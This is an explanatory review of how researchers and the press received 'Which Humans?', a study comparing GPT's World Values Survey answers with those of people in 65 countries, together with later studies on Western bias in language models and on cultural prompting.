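# How Researchers and the Press Received "Which Humans?", the Study of Western Bias in Language Models

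## What "Which Humans?" measured, what it found and how it was reported

*Which Humans?* (2023), by Atari, Xue and colleagues, studied whose psychology is most similar to that of large language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. The five researchers, who listed Harvard University's Department of Human Evolutionary Biology as their address, gave GPT, OpenAI's family of models, a long international questionnaire about values and two short psychological tasks. They then compared GPT's answers with those of people in dozens of countries. GPT's answers were closest to those of people in rich Western democracies, and the resemblance weakened the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States.

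The title "Which Humans?" is an objection to comparing language models with "humans" in general. OpenAI had introduced GPT-4 with a claim of "human-level performance" on some professional and academic tests, and some social scientists were proposing to use models in place of people in experiments. Atari and colleagues replied that populations differ widely in their values, thinking styles and ideas of the self, so such a comparison means little unless it specifies which humans.

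### WEIRD people, the World Values Survey and cultural distance

In *The weirdest people in the world?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) had already made this complaint about psychology, pointing out that behavioural scientists routinely made broad claims about human psychology from samples drawn entirely from Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic (WEIRD) societies, very often from American undergraduates. A Neuroanthropology blog post, *We agree it’s WEIRD, but is it WEIRD enough?* (2010), identified a further claim as more controversial, that where good cross-cultural research exists, WEIRD people tend to be outliers in traits including visual perception, cooperation and the sense of fairness. Joseph Henrich is also the senior author of *Which Humans?*, which extends the argument from psychology's human subjects to language models.

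The acronym WEIRD is a poor measure, as the researchers who coined it acknowledge. In *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, 2024), they and five co-authors criticise a large replication project that had scored countries letter by letter and split them into WEIRD and non-WEIRD. They call WEIRD a "consciousness-raising device" and recommend a continuous measure of cultural distance instead.

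Any such measure requires asking many populations the same questions. The usual source is the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated survey on religion, family, trust, politics, migration and other topics. Its seventh wave ran from mid-2017 to early 2022. Interviewers mostly visited people at home, and the samples represent all adults in private households in each country.

The best-known summary of the survey is a chart by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One axis runs from traditional values (religion, deference to authority, family ties) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (such as environmental protection, equality and a say in decisions). *The interplay of migration and cultural similarity between countries*, a study of Facebook data, clearly explains both axes. A recent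 version of the chart covers 111 societies, according to the German news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft. Countries move on the chart over time, becoming more secular and self-expressive as their populations grow richer and better educated, according to the World Values Survey. Some studies of language models plot the model as a point on this chart, but Atari and colleagues drew their own map from the full set of questions.

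Their measure of cultural distance came from earlier work in which Henrich had taken part. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, borrowed the fixation index from population genetics, where it measures how separate two populations are. They treated each survey question as a location in the genome and each answer as a gene variant. For a single question,

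F = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

where H_T is the chance that two people drawn at random from both countries combined give different answers, and H_g is the same chance for two people from one country. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of people in one country and 20% in another say yes, and that the two samples are equally large. Two people from the same country then disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. In the combined population half say yes, so the probability is 0.5, and the distance is (0.5 − 0.32) / 0.5 = 0.36. Countries with identical answers score 0; two countries in which everybody gives opposite answers score 1. The overall distance is the average over all questions.

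This has an advantage over comparing national averages, because two countries can have the same average even when opinion is spread quite differently. Muthukrishna and colleagues also merged graded answers, counting "very important" and "rather important" as the same answer, because some populations choose the ends of a scale more often than others.

On the resulting American scale, Canada (0.026), Australia (0.035) and Great Britain (0.046) are close to the United States, while Pakistan (0.178) and Egypt (0.234) are far from it. Less intuitively, Germany (0.080) and the Netherlands (0.079) are no nearer than Mexico (0.077) or Brazil (0.072), and Sweden and Japan are equally far away (0.115). Muthukrishna and colleagues say that the scale may serve as a proxy for WEIRDness, but they warn that countries which all count as WEIRD can be a considerable distance apart. The scale doesn't seem to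 depend on the genetic formula, because Liew, Hamamura and Uchida (2025), in *Machine Learning Culture*, replicated earlier distance measures centred on the United States and China by training classifiers to predict respondents' countries from their WVS answers.

### Giving GPT the survey

Atari and colleagues asked GPT the World Values Survey questions through OpenAI's API and sampled 1,000 responses to each. After cleaning the data, they compared GPT's answers on the remaining 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations, in effect treating GPT as a 66th country.

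The main text calls the model only "GPT". It quotes the prompts for the two smaller tasks but not the one for the survey. It refers readers to a Methods section for such details, but the copy on Harvard's website lacks that section. Readers of that copy cannot tell whether the survey answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or an older model, which makes it harder to repeat the test or compare a newer model.

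The 1,000 responses need a gloss too, since the number invites comparison with a national sample of 1,000 people. Atari, Xue and Park themselves later helped to explain why that comparison fails. A language model assigns each possible next word i a score z_i and picks it with probability

P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

where T, the "temperature", sets how far the choice strays from the likeliest word. Repeating one prompt therefore reveals how sure the model is of its answer. Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024), in *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, liken the procedure to asking one participant the same question again and again, and they list *Which Humans?* among the studies that used it. When they gave GPT-3.5 a moral questionnaire 1,000 times, its answers varied 43 to 121 times less than those of people from 19 populations,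 depending on the moral domain. The objection does little damage to the main results of *Which Humans?*, because those rest on average answers. It would sink any attempt to read the 1,000 responses as a spread of opinion.

"Which Humans?" first used hierarchical cluster analysis, which groups the most similar cases step by step, with all variables on a common scale. GPT was closest to the United States and Uruguay, followed by a cluster of Canada, Northern Ireland, New Zealand, Great Britain, Australia, Andorra, Germany and the Netherlands. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the furthest away. Uruguay's closeness is surprising, and the main text does not explain it. The researchers then repeated the mapping on six groups of questions, on topics such as happiness, trust and economic values. The pattern was similar across all six, and GPT was especially close to WEIRD populations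 in political attitudes.

### How to read the correlation of −.70

The paper's most quoted number is r = −.70, a correlation of correlations computed in two steps.

The researchers first calculate each country's similarity to GPT by correlating the country's average answers to all the items with GPT's average answers to the same items. A high correlation means that GPT tends to score high on the items where the country scores high and low where it scores low. They then correlate these similarity scores with cultural distance from the United States, using each country as one data point. The table shows the procedure with invented numbers for three countries and four items, each on a ten-point scale.

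| | Importance of religion | Trust in strangers | Obedience in children | Acceptance of divorce | Similarity to GPT (step 1) | Distance from the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 3 | 7 | 2 | 8 | | |
| Country A | 4 | 6 | 3 | 7 | .99 | 0.03 |
| Country B | 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 | .47 | 0.10 |
| Country C | 8 | 5 | 6 | 5 | −.72 | 0.18 |

The last two columns have a correlation of −.98, which means that more distant countries are less similar to GPT. The first step does not account for the overall level of the answers, so if Country A's answers were all two points higher, its similarity would still be .99.

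In the real data, 49 of the 65 countries had a distance score, and the second step gave a correlation of r = −.70. Using only rank order gave −.72, so the result does not depend on a few extreme countries. Neighbouring countries are hardly independent cases, but the relationship remained clear in a model that allowed for geography (slope −0.90, standard error 0.16). The correlation therefore looks robust as a description of the data, though the paper is not quite consistent about what it is evidence for.

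In the abstract, Atari and colleagues attach r = −.70 to GPT's "performance on cognitive psychological tasks". In the body, they calculate it entirely from WVS answers. They introduce the thinking-style task afterwards as an additional test, explicitly contrasting "cognitive" with "attitudinal" measures. The body must be right, since it contains the calculation. Someone who reads only the abstract will think that GPT's reasoning grows less like people's as one moves away from America, when the figure concerns opinions on things like religion, trust and politics. *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* similarly describes GPT as leaning towards WEIRD-like responses "on cognitive tasks", probably following this abstract.

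Both variables also come from the World Values Survey (WVS). Muthukrishna and colleagues computed their distances from the 2005–2009 and 2010–2014 waves, and similarity to GPT comes from the next wave. Different people answered, but many of the questions recur and national values change slowly. If GPT's answers are close to Americans', countries whose answers differ from Americans' will almost inevitably tend to differ from GPT's too. The correlation of −.70 is therefore a fair summary of where GPT lies among the nations, but it is not a second finding separate from the cluster analysis.

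The comparison with development statistics does not have this problem, because those figures come from outside the survey. Similarity to GPT correlated at .85 with the United Nations' Human Development Index, at .85 with income per person (on a logarithmic scale) and at .69 with the share of the population that uses the internet. Atari and colleagues present these as robustness checks, and they do support the general claim. But the correlations of .85 are a good deal stronger than the .70 for cultural distance from the United States. Development or income accounts for about 72% of the variation between countries in similarity to GPT, and cultural distance for about 49%. The comparison is rough, because the main text does not give the number of countries in the development figures. It still suggests that GPT's answers track wealth and schooling at least as closely as they track cultural closeness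 to the United States. Part of the reason may be that the scale of cultural distance has oddities, such as placing Germany no closer to the United States than Mexico.

As another check, the researchers ran a principal components analysis, which condenses many variables into a few composite dimensions. The first two dimensions held 34.3% of the variation and gave much the same result as before. On the third and fourth, GPT was an outlier from all the human populations, which the abstract mentions but retellings tend to omit. GPT's nearest neighbours are still WEIRD, but no nation answers quite as it does. The paper leaves the content of the third and fourth dimensions to its supplement. It suggests that a model might differ from every population partly because companies train models to avoid harmful or offensive content, which real people produce plenty of.

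### Thinking style and the "average person"

The cognitive evidence comes from the triad task. Participants see three items, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and say which two are most closely related. Psychologists call pairing by abstract category (hair and beard) analytic thinking, and pairing by functional relationship (hair and shampoo) holistic thinking. WEIRD people pair by category more often. Atari and colleagues queried GPT 1,100 times with 20 triads and compared its answers with those of 31 human populations. Its answers were closest to those of people from the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

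This result agrees with the survey's, but the human data are weaker. All but one of the comparison groups took the task on yourmorals.org, a research website whose visitors may not represent their countries as well as a WVS sample does. The exception was the Mapuche, an indigenous people of Chile and Argentina, whom researchers interviewed individually. Abdurahman and colleagues also caution that published psychological tasks, such as this one, may be in a model's training text, in which case the model may be recalling answers.

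For the last task, the researchers adapted a test in which people complete sentences beginning "I am…". WEIRD people tend to list personal attributes, while people elsewhere more often mention social roles and kin. The researchers asked GPT to list ten ways in which "an average person" might identify themselves, again 1,100 times. As they had predicted, it mostly listed personal characteristics. Atari and colleagues conclude that GPT takes the average human to be WEIRD, which most humans are not. But the human participants had described themselves, while GPT was describing someone else. The result therefore concerns how the model represents people, and adds little on whether the model itself has a WEIRD self-concept.

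"Which Humans?" sums up its explanation for the bias as "WEIRD in, WEIRD out": people in WEIRD countries write most of the text on the internet, mostly in English, and some 3.6 billion people had no internet access in 2023. The paper hedges this explanation, calling training data the "most likely" source of the bias in its discussion and using the word "possibly" in its conclusion. No experiment in the paper varies the training data or separates its effect from that of later training on human feedback, so the explanation remains a plausible conjecture.

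### Publication and coverage

In November 2026, more than three years after *Which Humans?* was released as a preprint, Harvard University still listed it as a working paper on Henrich's *Working Papers* page and his laboratory's *Publications* page.

The paper attracted public attention immediately. Henrich announced it on Twitter on 23 September 2023, and the economics blog Marginal Revolution reposted the announcement under the title *Does GPT represent a triumph of WEIRD values?* (2023), with the reply "Yes, in short". In his summary, Henrich correctly stated that the greater a place's cultural distance from the US, the lower its correlation with GPT, a point that is muddled in the abstract.

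The paper resurfaced on 29 December 2025, when the user surprisetalk (2025) posted it to Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where it drew a small thread. One commenter found it unsurprising that a model should mimic the countries whose websites supplied its text. Another welcomed the bias, arguing that the written record now leans towards classical liberalism and human rights, and that the average view of everyone alive, or of everyone who ever lived, would probably be worse. A third wondered whether some collectivism might be a useful corrective. These last two commenters disagreed about which values a model ought to have, a question that correlations with survey data cannot settle. Someone also asked whether newer models had become better or worse.

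Press claims that resemble those in *Which Humans?* sometimes come from other research. The Diplomat's *The 3 AI Problem* (2025), an article on Chinese, European and American chatbots, opens with the WEIRD values of language models, but its evidence is an unnamed 2024 paper that grouped GPT with English-speaking Protestant societies. *Mohammad Atari Discusses Research on the Morality of AI*, an undated notice from UMass Amherst, where Atari now works, reports that an article on AI morality had cited the research. The notice also presents the conjecture in *Which Humans?* about causes as fact, stating that models parrot WEIRD values "due to the data that was used to train the models".

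The fullest press account is MacAndrew's (2026) interview with Atari for the technology publisher TechDay, *AI may sound human...but whose values does it reflect?* It explains the design well, including how the study treats the model as one more country. The article names Germany, Britain, Australia and New Zealand as statistically closest to ChatGPT, but in the paper those four belong to the second group, behind the United States and Uruguay. The article also applies the result to "modern AI systems", although the data were by then at least two and a half years old. Atari did tell MacAndrew that his team had since repeated the survey with newer models and in Spanish, and that the results had barely changed.

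## Survey studies that compare models' default answers with people's

"Which Humans?" collected default answers, which are the answers a model gives when the prompt names no country or culture. Other researchers had already looked for American values in language models, and three months before the preprint appeared, the AI company Anthropic had published a similar result for one of its own models.

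### Early evidence from GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Johnson, Panai and colleagues (2022), in *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent*, asked GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to summarise texts that express clear values, many of which conflicted with majority opinion in the United States. GPT-3 sometimes reversed a text's message, turning a section of Australia's firearms law into a warning about lost liberties and a speech by Angela Merkel in favour of admitting refugees into a case for limiting immigration. The researchers ran each test three to five times, and almost every batch contained at least one summary with altered values. The altered values were often closer to majority opinion in the US.

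This study compared GPT-3's summaries of texts with American answers to the World Values Survey, which the researchers looked up afterwards. This is a loose test, since GPT-3 never answered the survey itself. When a summary of a United Nations text on reproductive choice leaned against abortion, for example, the researchers noted that 61.8% of American respondents had placed abortion in the less justifiable half of a ten-point scale. People in many countries that are more religious would do the same, so the figure doesn't show that the summary reflects distinctly American values. Other errors look more like poor summarising than cultural bias: one French summary described a passage from Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* as a call to rape. The paper is best read as a collection of suggestive cases. It has still been influential, with more than 240 citations by March 2026, according to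 *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis that also criticises later survey studies.

*Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares ChatGPT's answers to a questionnaire with those of people in five countries. The 24 questions, by the psychologist Geert Hofstede, yield six scores per country on traits such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. The correlation between ChatGPT's six scores and those of the human respondents was .70 for the United States, .26 for Spain, −.06 for Japan, −.66 for Germany and −.77 for China.

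Every prompt in this study named a nationality ("For an average American…"), so it tested how well ChatGPT describes five peoples. Later writers sometimes treat it as evidence that ChatGPT is American by default, which it didn't test. ChatGPT did best with Americans, but even that result is uncertain, because a correlation over six data points can easily arise by chance (p = .12 for the American figure). Slightly rewording the English prompt lowered the American correlation from .70 to .41. "Which Humans?" used far more questions and countries, and is much stronger evidence.

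### Which Americans?

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, stayed within the United States. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center and compared the answers of nine models, made by OpenAI and AI21 Labs, with those of 60 demographic groups. Instead of sampling answers repeatedly, they read off the probability that a model assigned to each answer letter. This gives a distribution of answers for the model, which they compared with a group's distribution by the formula

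A = (1/|Q|) Σ_q [1 − WD(D₁(q), D₂(q)) / (N − 1)]

Here Q is the set of questions, D₁(q) and D₂(q) are the two distributions for question q, and N is the number of answer options. WD, the Wasserstein distance, is the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other, counted in steps along the answer scale. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3 = .67, while one that always answers "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

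By this measure, all 60 groups were closer to the American public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Which groups a model resembled most depended on its training. Base models, which have only learned to continue text from the internet, were closest to moderates and people on low incomes. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback, meaning people's ratings of answers, were closer to liberal, wealthy and well-educated Americans. AI21's feedback-trained model did not show this shift.

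The scores for one OpenAI base model, davinci, and a later feedback-trained one, text-davinci-003, show what changed.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | .772 | .661 | −.111 |
| Liberal | .774 | .721 | −.053 |
| Income below $30,000 | .801 | .692 | −.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | .777 | .708 | −.069 |

The later model was less like all four groups, including liberals. It had moved furthest from conservatives and the poor, so it was now closest to liberals and the rich. Part of the overall drop arose because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer. For instance, it approved of Joe Biden more uniformly than any large group of Americans does.

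"Which Humans?" could not have revealed any of this, because it reduces each country to its average answers. A model that is close to the American average may be close to some Americans and quite far from others. The finding about income and education also fits Atari and colleagues' own data, in which similarity to GPT rises steeply with a country's level of development. But a study confined to Americans cannot establish whether the worst-matched Americans, such as the over-65s and the widowed, are still better matched than most Pakistanis or Ethiopians.

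### GlobalOpinionQA

Anthropic's researchers supplied one. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, assembled GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions with the answers that people in many countries gave. Pew's international surveys supplied 2,203 of them and the World Values Survey 353. The similarity between model m and country c is

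S_mc = (1/n) Σ_q [1 − JSD(P_m(q), P_c(q))]

where n is the number of questions, P_m(q) is the model's distribution over the answers to question q and P_c(q) is the country's. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance. To calculate it, one averages the two distributions into a mixture M and measures how far each is from M:

JSD(P, R) = √[½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(R‖M)], with KL(P‖M) = Σ_i P_i log₂(P_i / M_i)

The result is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this measure ignores the order of the answers. In the example above, the model that always answers "a fair amount" and the one that always answers "not at all" would both score 0.

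Durmus and colleagues asked one Anthropic model the questions in three ways. When they used the pollsters' original wording, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. This agrees well with "Which Humans?", and the similarity to South American answers makes Uruguay's place beside the United States in that study seem less likely to be a fluke.

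In the second condition, the researchers asked the model how someone from each of six countries would answer. Its answers moved towards those of the named country, but sometimes overshot badly. By default, the model assigned a probability of 0.8% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is "morally unacceptable". When the prompt named Russia, this rose to 73.9%, although only about 31% of Russians gave that answer, the same share as Americans.

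In the third condition, the model received the questions translated into Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Translation did not make its answers most similar to those of people who speak the language. Asked in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians.

A model can answer more like Americans than like people from any other country surveyed and still differ widely from Americans. Asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Comparing whole distributions of answers detects such gaps better than the correlations in "Which Humans?", which ignore the overall level of the answers.

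Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), who reused GlobalOpinionQA in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, point out that pollsters put most of its questions to only a few countries. Two countries' scores may therefore rest on largely different questions. The countries in "Which Humans?" answered largely the same questionnaire, which makes its ranking of them easier to trust. Unlike Durmus and colleagues, Atari and colleagues also related similarity to cultural distance and development, and added tasks that do not ask for opinions.

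### Later models

*Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia, 2025) bears on whether the results from 2023 still hold. The researchers gave the WVS to five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Meta's Llama-3, the Chinese model Qwen, and BLOOM, whose training text covers 46 languages. They call "Which Humans?" "preliminary evidence from unpublished work", which is a fair description of a preprint, but they also adopt its method of sampling many answers to each question.

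They ranked countries by similarity to each model and compared these rankings with the countries' rankings on each of the five components of WEIRD. All the correlations were positive, so the broad pattern extends beyond OpenAI's models. The correlations were strongest for democracy (.42 for GPT-3.5, .30 for BLOOM and Qwen). The two models with more multilingual training were generally the least WEIRD.

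Atari and colleagues found a correlation of .85 between similarity to GPT and income per person, whereas Zhou and colleagues found only .17 for GPT-3.5 and .16 for GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that tends to be lower than the ordinary kind, but an ordinary correlation of .85 would normally correspond to a tau of about .65. The rest of the gap may come from the similarity measures, since Zhou and colleagues compared distributions of answers and Atari and colleagues correlated averages. The link with national wealth therefore looks less secure than "Which Humans?" alone would suggest.

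In June 2026, The Economist ran 25 models through the survey and plotted them on Inglehart and Welzel's map of countries' values. The investor Tunguz (2026) reports that most of the models fell in the self-expression half of the map. Many were also secular and far from most countries. But the models were far from each other too, and a company's nationality was a poor predictor of its model's position. OpenAI's GPT-4o was almost in the same place as the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. DeepSeek's own V4 Flash was at the opposite end of the traditional-secular axis from R1. It is therefore risky to treat language models in 2026 as having a single set of values, even if most lean the same way. The test was too early to include the strongest models of late 2026.

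The repeat that Atari described to MacAndrew, with newer models and in Spanish, suggests more stability. But the interview gives no figures and does not name the models, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is. Spanish is also an easy test, because Uruguay was already among the countries closest to GPT, and a model that shifted towards Spanish speakers might not shift very far.

In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu put 260 WVS items to GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. This need not contradict Atari's repeat or Durmus and colleagues' third condition, because answers can change a great deal between languages without coming to match those of the people who speak them. The clustering does mean that a result obtained in English, like most of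 those above, may describe only a model's answers in English.

### Should models be less WEIRD?

Zhou and colleagues question the assumption, common in this literature, that resemblance to WEIRD populations is a fault to correct. They had three models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) judge by majority vote whether each survey answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or one of three regional charters, from South-East Asia, the Arab world and Africa. According to their abstract, less WEIRD models such as BLOOM and Qwen were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights.

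The percentages are percentage-point differences from GPT-4, which had the lowest rate under the Universal Declaration, at 11.9%. The rate was 13.9% for GPT-3.5, 14.0% for Qwen, 14.7% for Llama-3 and 15.6% for BLOOM. GPT-3.5, which the researchers identify as the most WEIRD model, had almost the same rate as Qwen, one of the least WEIRD, and had the highest rate of the five under the South-East Asian charter. Both GPT-3.5 and BLOOM agreed that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, which is one of the abstract's two examples of a harmful answer.

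The measurements are also too rough to detect gaps this small reliably. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 150 verdicts by hand, with an expert settling their disagreements, and found that the judging models were right 91% of the time. An error rate of 9% could easily obscure a difference of two to four points. Some verdicts are also odd. For example, BLOOM and GPT-4 answered that opposition candidates are prevented from running "fairly often", and the judging models counted this as a violation of political rights, though the answer describes elections without endorsing the practice.

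A closer match between a model's answers and a population's is not always desirable. When asked whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife, GPT-3.5 chose "never", as did 91% of New Zealanders but only 23% of people in Tajikistan. Few people would want a model to move towards the Tajik average on that question. Santurkar and colleagues similarly warn developers against treating their own scores as targets, because matching some groups more closely could mean matching racist views.

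Most WVS questions, though, concern matters that no human-rights charter settles, such as how important leisure is or how far to trust strangers. It is hard to see why a model used worldwide should lean towards New Zealand's answers to these. Zhou and colleagues suggest training models on explicit human-rights principles, which could in theory protect answers about rights and leave the others open. However, the training of Anthropic's model already included principles based on the Universal Declaration and others that encouraged non-American perspectives, and its default answers were still most like those of Americans and people in similar countries.

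### Training text or human feedback?

"Which Humans?" attributes the bias to training text, with some hedging. By 2026, Atari was telling MacAndrew that both the training text and the human feedback caused it. This matters in practice because a company can hire different raters far more easily than it can replace the internet text it trains on.

The argument that Western bias comes from training text starts with GPT-3, whose training text was 93% English. A rewritten version of Johnson and colleagues' paper, *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026), treats GPT-3's behaviour as a baseline because the model predates extensive fine-tuning. If GPT-3's altered summaries reflect American values, human feedback cannot be the whole explanation. Durmus and colleagues report in a footnote that, to their surprise, the amount of human-feedback training did not strongly affect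 whose opinions their model matched.

Santurkar and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, at least for OpenAI's models. The groups those models resembled after feedback training matched the raters OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. Santurkar and colleagues do not call this proof, because OpenAI has not published who rated answers for its commercial models.

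The most direct evidence comes from Ryan and colleagues, who compared nine open models at successive stages of training. They started with two base models, Llama 2 and Mistral, and followed them through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and preference tuning (training on rankings of answers). For a fair comparison, they used only the 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that pollsters had asked in each of seven countries.

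Before this later training, Llama 2's answers agreed with Americans' only slightly more than with Jordanians' (by 0.3 percentage points) or Chinese people's (1.4), and less than with Nigerians' (by 2.5). The chat version's answers agreed more with Americans' than with Jordanians' by 4.5 points, Chinese people's by 3.1 and Nigerians' by 3.5. Agreement with Germans and Australians did not change significantly relative to Americans. The other models showed similar trends, and all of them went from agreeing more with Nigerians to agreeing more with Americans.

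At face value, this counts against "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", since models trained only on internet text hardly leaned American at all, but their lean may have been hidden by how evenly they spread their answers. Durmus and colleagues note that base models spread their probability more evenly over the options than feedback-trained ones do, and an even spread is about equally far from every population's answers. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of Americans and 30% of Jordanians answer yes to a question, and that a base model answers yes with probability 55%. The model is 15 points from the Americans and 25 from the Jordanians, a gap of 10. If later training only raises the probability of yes to 95%, the distances become 25 and 65, a gap of 40. The lean came from the original training text, but it shows up clearly only after the later training. Sharper answers alone would less readily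 explain the switch over Nigeria, unless Nigerians' answers happen to be more evenly spread than Americans'.

The later training does not always involve human raters either. GPT-4, rather than people, produced the rankings for three of Ryan and colleagues' four chat models. A lack of foreign raters cannot be the direct cause in those three, although GPT-4 may have passed on preferences from its own training.

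A further experiment by Ryan and colleagues suggests that the effect of preference tuning depends on the topic. They tested Starling's reward model, which scores answers during preference tuning, on 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. Its ranking of countries correlated at .93 with a 2017 Gallup poll of Americans and at .85 with one from 2023. Yet the chat model trained with it did not adopt this ranking and roughly kept its base model's preferences. Ryan and colleagues infer that preference tuning has little influence on subjects it doesn't cover, so the model keeps the preferences it learned from its original training text.

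Surveys of default answers cannot by themselves show whether a model's bias comes from its training text or its raters, because both explanations usually predict the same answers. Anthropic's model, for instance, had learned mostly from English text, and most of its raters were North American, so either could explain its resemblance to Americans. Comparing stages of training helps, but Ryan and colleagues used models released by others, in which the example answers, the rankings and the tuning method all varied together. They say they could not test individual changes. A proper test would be to train copies of one model on different text, or with raters from different countries, and then give every copy the same survey.

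## Experiments that ask models to take another culture's perspective

"Which Humans?" mainly tested the answers models give by default. Experiments that name a country test how well a model predicts the values of people there. A model can do well on either test and poorly on the other. For example, a model whose own answers resemble Americans' may still predict how Egyptians would answer, much as an American sociologist might. The default affects someone in Cairo who asks for advice without mentioning Egypt, while a researcher who wants to replace Egyptian survey respondents with a model depends on its predictions about Egyptians.

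### Cultural prompting

Telling a model to answer as a person from a given country would is called cultural prompting. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, gave it a broad early test; the version published in 2024 covers five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Each model answered ten survey questions as "an average human being", and then again as an average human being born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. The ten questions, on matters such as happiness, trust, God, abortion and national pride, are those behind the Inglehart-Welzel map. The researchers could therefore place each set of answers on the map and measure how far it was from the real population:

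d = √[(x_m − x_c)² + (y_m − y_c)²]

Here x is the position on the survival to self-expression axis, y the position on the traditional to secular axis, m the model and c the country. To reduce the influence of wording, Tao and colleagues averaged over ten versions of the prompt, except for GPT-3, where they used only one. Averaging offers some protection against the erratic steering that Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell later reported.

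| Model | Average distance, no country named | Average distance, country named | Countries with a better fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 80.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |

When the prompt named no country, all five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, which Tao and colleagues note is consistent with "Which Humans?". But Uruguay, which was beside the United States at the top of Atari and colleagues' ranking, is about 1.57 from GPT-4o on the map, while Finland is 0.20 away. The prompt also asked the models to answer as an average human being, so the baseline is not quite a default answer. An accurate answer to that prompt would be near the middle of the map rather than close to Finland.

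Naming a country usually improved a model's fit to that country, sometimes by a lot. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But its distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. A model with an accurate picture of Finns would have stayed close to Finland. Although the average distance fell, GPT-4o's fit did not improve for 29% of countries.

The map is also a coarse test. Its two axes account for 39% of the variation in people's answers to the ten questions. A model's answers can be too religious on one question and too permissive on another, and still put it in roughly the right place on the map.

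### The language and wording of the request

Instead of naming a country, researchers can write the prompt in its language. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, ElNokrashy and colleagues (2024) had models play survey respondents from Egypt and the United States. The models matched real respondents' answers better when the prompt was in the country's dominant language. The researchers also proposed "anthropological prompting", which asks the model to reason about the respondent's circumstances and culture before it answers. Their prompts already described the respondent, so language was an additional cue. It was the only cue in Durmus and colleagues' translation test, where it was not enough.

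Later evidence also suggests that language is a weak cue. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) reports two experiments in which six models judged moral dilemmas in nine languages. In the first, language accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in the ratings. In the second, ratings differed more between languages when a story left it unclear whether institutions were working properly. These differences correlated with the actual quality of institutions only when the author excluded Chinese from the analysis. The author made that choice after seeing the data, so the correlation is tentative and needs further testing.

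The wording of the request matters more. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They introduced the country in three ways: "I am from Egypt", "Answer as if you are from Egypt", and "How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?" The score is

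alignment gain = d(B, H) − d(R, H)

where B is the model's answer in English with no country named, R its answer to the new prompt, H the distribution of human answers, and d a distance from 0 to 1. For GPT-5.4 the average gain was 0.007 when the user merely mentioned being from the country, 0.031 for role-play and 0.073 for prediction. Prediction also did best for Gemini and Qwen, while for Claude the three were about equal.

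At best, GPT-5.4 closed only about a fifth of the original gap of 0.343. Part of the gap could never close, because the model gave one answer to each question while people disagreed with each other. The gains were largest on religion. By country, they were large for Jordan, Egypt and India and very small for Britain, Canada and the United States. On trust in institutions, GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated how trusting Indians are compared with people in other countries and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report.

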